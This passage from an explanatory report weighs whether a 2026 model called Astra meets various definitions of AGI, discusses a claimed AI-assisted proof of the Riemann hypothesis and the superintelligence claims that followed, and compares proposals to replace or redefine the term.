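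| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | handle a wide range of topics and tasks, including some it wasn't trained for | results in mathematics, programming, office work and unfamiliar games | Met |
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | do almost all cognitive tasks that people can | strong but uneven results; no agreed list of tasks | Untested |
| Legg | do what people typically can, with no failures after a long search | no organised search published | Untested |
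| OpenAI's charter | outperform people at most economically valuable work | 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench; no broad comparison with workers | Untested |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | no ranking against skilled adults | Untested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | score 100% across ten abilities | no published score; GPT-5 scored 57% | Untested |
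| ARC Prize | learn any skill people can, as efficiently | fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, in the better harness | Untested beyond games |
| METR | do the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects lasting months | no results on projects that long | Untested |
| Forecasting Research Institute | beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | at best 15.8% of MBABench's financial models | Unmet |
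| Marcus and Brundage | manage eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | one or two, by Marcus's count | Unmet so far |
| Coffee test | make coffee in a stranger's home | no attempt; 7% at cleaning a desktop in simulation | Untested |

Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. MBABench's results don't include top financial analysts, so judging the Forecasting Research Institute's standard unmet requires assuming that good analysts would pass far more than a sixth of the tasks. A system that falls short of Marcus and Brundage's list could still be AGI. If OpenAI's charter includes physical work, as some readers think, Astra is very unlikely to qualify, given its results with robots.

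Astra clearly meets only the least demanding definition, which earlier models had already met. It hasn't been tested against most of the others. Brockman and Huang therefore had no good evidence that Astra was an AGI in any stricter sense, but for most of these definitions there isn't enough evidence to flatly deny it either. Some of the missing tests would be cheap to run. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's experiment with GPT-4.5 needed fewer than 300 participants, and someone could repeat it with Astra. Ranking Astra against skilled adults in dozens of professions would cost far more.

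*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that existing systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition it considered, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. DeepMind's levels, the battery of human abilities and Chollet's measure of learning did not, and the economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so others might get different results.

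### From AGI to superintelligence

By November some of the people making announcements had moved on to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best people in virtually every field. They did so after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* describes the proof as lying within 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument.

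The proof seems to be correct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the mathematicians who maintain Lean and its library have verified it. According to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and the proof had passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not yet recognised it.

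Elon Musk responded by declaring that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't identify a model or give any evidence beyond the proof. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote, slightly more cautiously, that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* sets out Wang's argument. He considers the Riemann hypothesis harder than the intellectual problems in nearly every other field. If AI can solve it, he reasons, then a lack of specialist knowledge, context and know-how must have held AI back elsewhere, not a lack of raw intelligence.

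But almost every job requires know-how and context, which people usually get by learning at work and remembering what they learned. Most definitions of AGI test for some of this, so a system could have all the raw intelligence that Wang describes and still not be an AGI. Mathematics also suits current AI unusually well, because software can check a proof exactly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws an alarming conclusion from the proof, but even he expects its methods to carry over to things that one can definitely test. He thinks improving AI is one of them.

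The AGI Society's warning applies here too. Claude is a different system from Astra, and it didn't work alone. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests he contributed more earlier on. On DeepMind's grid, the proof might justify a Superhuman rating for a narrow system that does mathematics, but it wouldn't raise any system's general rating much, because that rating depends on performance across most cognitive tasks.

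Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, answered Musk with an example from outside mathematics. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he points out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and AI developers have billions of hours of recordings. Readers replied that a 17-year-old brings 17 years of experience to the first lesson, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. Both replies are reasonable, but LeCun's point about learning still holds, because teenagers learn to drive with far less driving experience than the systems have had.

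Some people in the field still speak of AGI as yet to come. In late November, Shane Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, Inc. Russia reports. He had seen both Astra and the Riemann proof by then, so he evidently didn't think either had settled the question. On 1 December, Altman predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to PTI's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). That prediction is about how intelligent the models will be, which is a different claim from generality.

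### Proposals for a better term

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as intelligence that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and that can also do useful things people can't. They argue that a good definition has to describe something possible, fit the term it defines and let people measure progress, and that every well-known definition of AGI fails at least one of these tests.

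Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence fails the first test because no system with finite resources could do well in every environment that a computer can describe. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that gains on some problems must lose on others. Definitions based on human abilities fail the second test because, in their view, human intelligence is not general. The definition in OpenAI's charter fails the third because the list of valuable tasks keeps growing.

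Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis says the brain is "extremely general" because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

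That is true, but it doesn't much weaken the ordinary idea of AGI. Most of the problems that the theorem averages over have no pattern, like predicting a long series of coin tosses, and nobody wants a machine for those. A definition that asks for roughly the breadth of human ability doesn't require solving them.

Goldfeder and colleagues think speed of learning gives them a clear measure. It does for a single task, but to compare two systems overall, somebody would still have to choose and weight the "important" tasks, as with Chollet's measure. Their standard is also superhuman, so adopting it would leave no word for a machine about as capable as a person.

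Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes the term "AGI" for a different reason. He finds it imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction and hype. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he used the term "powerful AI" instead. He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to use a computer in all the ways a person can. It could carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own and operate laboratory equipment or robots remotely. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

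The last condition is an improvement for anyone interested in the effects of AI. A million fast copies of a good biologist could change medicine in a way that one copy couldn't, and test scores don't measure how many copies a company can afford to run. But as a replacement for AGI, "powerful AI" has the same drawback as the superhuman proposal, because no human comes close to meeting it. The definition also doesn't specify the "most relevant fields", and the Riemann proof would count towards only one of them.

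Marcus has questioned the goal as well as the word, saying in a 2025 lecture reported by R&D World that AGI might not be the right thing to aim for at present. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and is useful to biologists even though it can't write a sonnet. This is a good argument about what to fund, but people would still need a word for the general systems that companies are trying to build.

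### Would any definition end the argument?

Perhaps no new wording would help. The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in the 1950s that people will always disagree about some concepts, such as art and democracy, because calling something art or a democracy praises it as well as describing it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests that AGI is at least partly like this. "Intelligent" is a compliment, the idea has many parts that people weigh differently, and people who favor one definition know that others use the word differently.

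The paper does not claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. One condition is that the rivals all recognise and claim to follow a shared example. Human intelligence is the obvious candidate, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that it is general.

If AGI is such a concept, more evidence about what systems can do won't end the argument by itself. The events of September partly support this, since Brockman and Knoop had seen the same ARC-AGI-3 scores but drew different conclusions. But evidence could narrow the dispute considerably. If a system passed every test in the table, people who define AGI by capability would have little left to argue about, though the results wouldn't persuade Feser, who thinks that computers only imitate intelligence.

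The meaning of the term has also drifted. Peter Voss, another early AGI researcher, recalls in Fortune (2025) that the group behind the term meant a system that could learn to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". Agüera y Arcas says that many people now use "AGI" for what he would call superintelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious. In 2025 Fortune found that the industry was avoiding the term altogether amid doubts about progress, but it reappeared at a product launch a year later.

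Even so, an imperfect term can be good enough for forecasting if its definition stays the same. If Legg has kept his definition, the rise from 50 to 65 per cent measures how much the events of 2026 changed his mind, even if it isn't the best one. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is for a much stricter definition, so its experts may disagree with Legg much less than it appears from the dates.

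Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate and reject this defence. They say wording is extremely important when it defines the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think of people as the model of generality may aim only to copy them. That could happen, and it is a reason for researchers to choose their goals carefully, but it doesn't show that forecasters or governments should give up the word.

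Whether the term is useful to governments depends on how they use it. Officials planning for the possibility that machines will do most office work can start on retraining and unemployment insurance without deciding whether the standard is the median professional or the top tenth. But if a law or contract takes effect when AGI arrives, a judge would have to pick one definition, and somebody would lose money as a result. Microsoft and OpenAI had such a contract, and they have since removed most of the provisions that depended on the term.

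*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes that before public bodies adopt anyone's definition, they ask who wrote it, who gains if a system meets it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change the definition later. Huang's announcement does badly on all of these questions because it had no definition and came from a supplier who stood to gain. ARC Prize does better because it publishes its criteria and scores and doesn't sell the models it tests. But it also writes the test, certifies the results and decides when to replace the test with a harder one, so a government that relied on it would be leaving all of this to one private foundation.
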